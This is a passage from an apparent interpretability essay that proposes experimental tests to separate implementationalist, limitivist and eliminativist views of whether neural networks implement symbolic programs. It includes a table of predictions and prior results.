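*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism on accuracy and simplicity together, and cites further work on them from 2024 and 2025. The published case is still very small, with networks that had only one layer and none of the plain layers of neurons found in language models. Gross and colleagues could shorten the part of the proof about copying only a little.

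### Tests that could separate the three positions

None of the three positions implies exact numerical predictions, and a defender could reject some of the predictions in the table below. These predictions are useful only if the researcher chooses the program, the inputs and the measure of fit before seeing the results. Otherwise a symbolic theorist can revise the program to fit them, and an opponent can keep searching until some activation happens to correlate with the program's errors.

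Edits also need the control mentioned earlier, a network known to follow the program exactly. In another test, McCoy and colleagues used networks with a known structure. Their formula handled new combinations of fillers and roles only if the network combined them systematically.

Researchers who remove the residual need to measure the network's pattern of errors as well as its accuracy, because the network might make different mistakes while giving the same number of right answers. If its characteristic errors disappear along with the residual, the residual was causing them. If they remain, they arise elsewhere or are already part of the symbolic structure.

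Adding noise can test whether a network protects its symbols. The self-correcting unit described earlier updates its activation x to 3x² − 2x³. If noise lowers x from 0.9 to 0.8, the difference of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.08 after one step and 0.03 after two. A network that implements a program through such units should undo small disturbances and fail only when a disturbance pushes an activation across a boundary. Averaging over many inputs can make sudden failures look gradual, so the test has to follow individual cases. It should also include an untrained network for comparison, since Gross and colleagues cite work that found error correction even in networks with random weights.

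Comparisons across network sizes or stages of training need to use the same program and the same interventions. A larger network will probably solve more problems whichever of the three views is right, so the test of limitivism is whether the network comes steadily closer to one particular program, including on problems where that program gives a wrong answer.

| Test | Implementationalism predicts | Limitivism predicts | Eliminativism predicts | Has anyone run it? |
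|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | The program keeps matching, apart from random slips | It matches when choices are clear and gets worse when they are close | It often fails on inputs unlike the training data | Yes, with mixed results. Huang and colleagues found short programs for small networks that handle longer inputs; Goodale and Mascarenhas found new queries that Lake and Baroni's network often got wrong |
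| Edits to one constituent | The same effect in every context | Nearly the same effect, with failures that depend on activations | Effects that vary widely with context | Yes. McCoy and colleagues report near-perfect results in small letter networks and an average of 0.903 in GPT-OSS, but the cause of the failures is unknown |
| Removal of the residual | No loss, and perhaps a gain | Most answers survive, but some errors or abilities change | A large loss | Partly. GPT-OSS lost at most 2.36 points on six tasks with simple, generated inputs; ordinary prose is untested |
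| Added noise | No effect until a disturbance crosses a boundary | Gradual decline, starting with close choices | Gradual decline unrelated to the program's symbols | Apparently not as a test of these positions |
| Change with scale or training | The residual vanishes once the network has learnt the program | The residual shrinks steadily towards zero | No steady approach to any symbolic program | Partly. Nanda and colleagues tracked a small network as it approached an algorithm made of waves; for language models, McCoy and colleagues leave open which limit matters |
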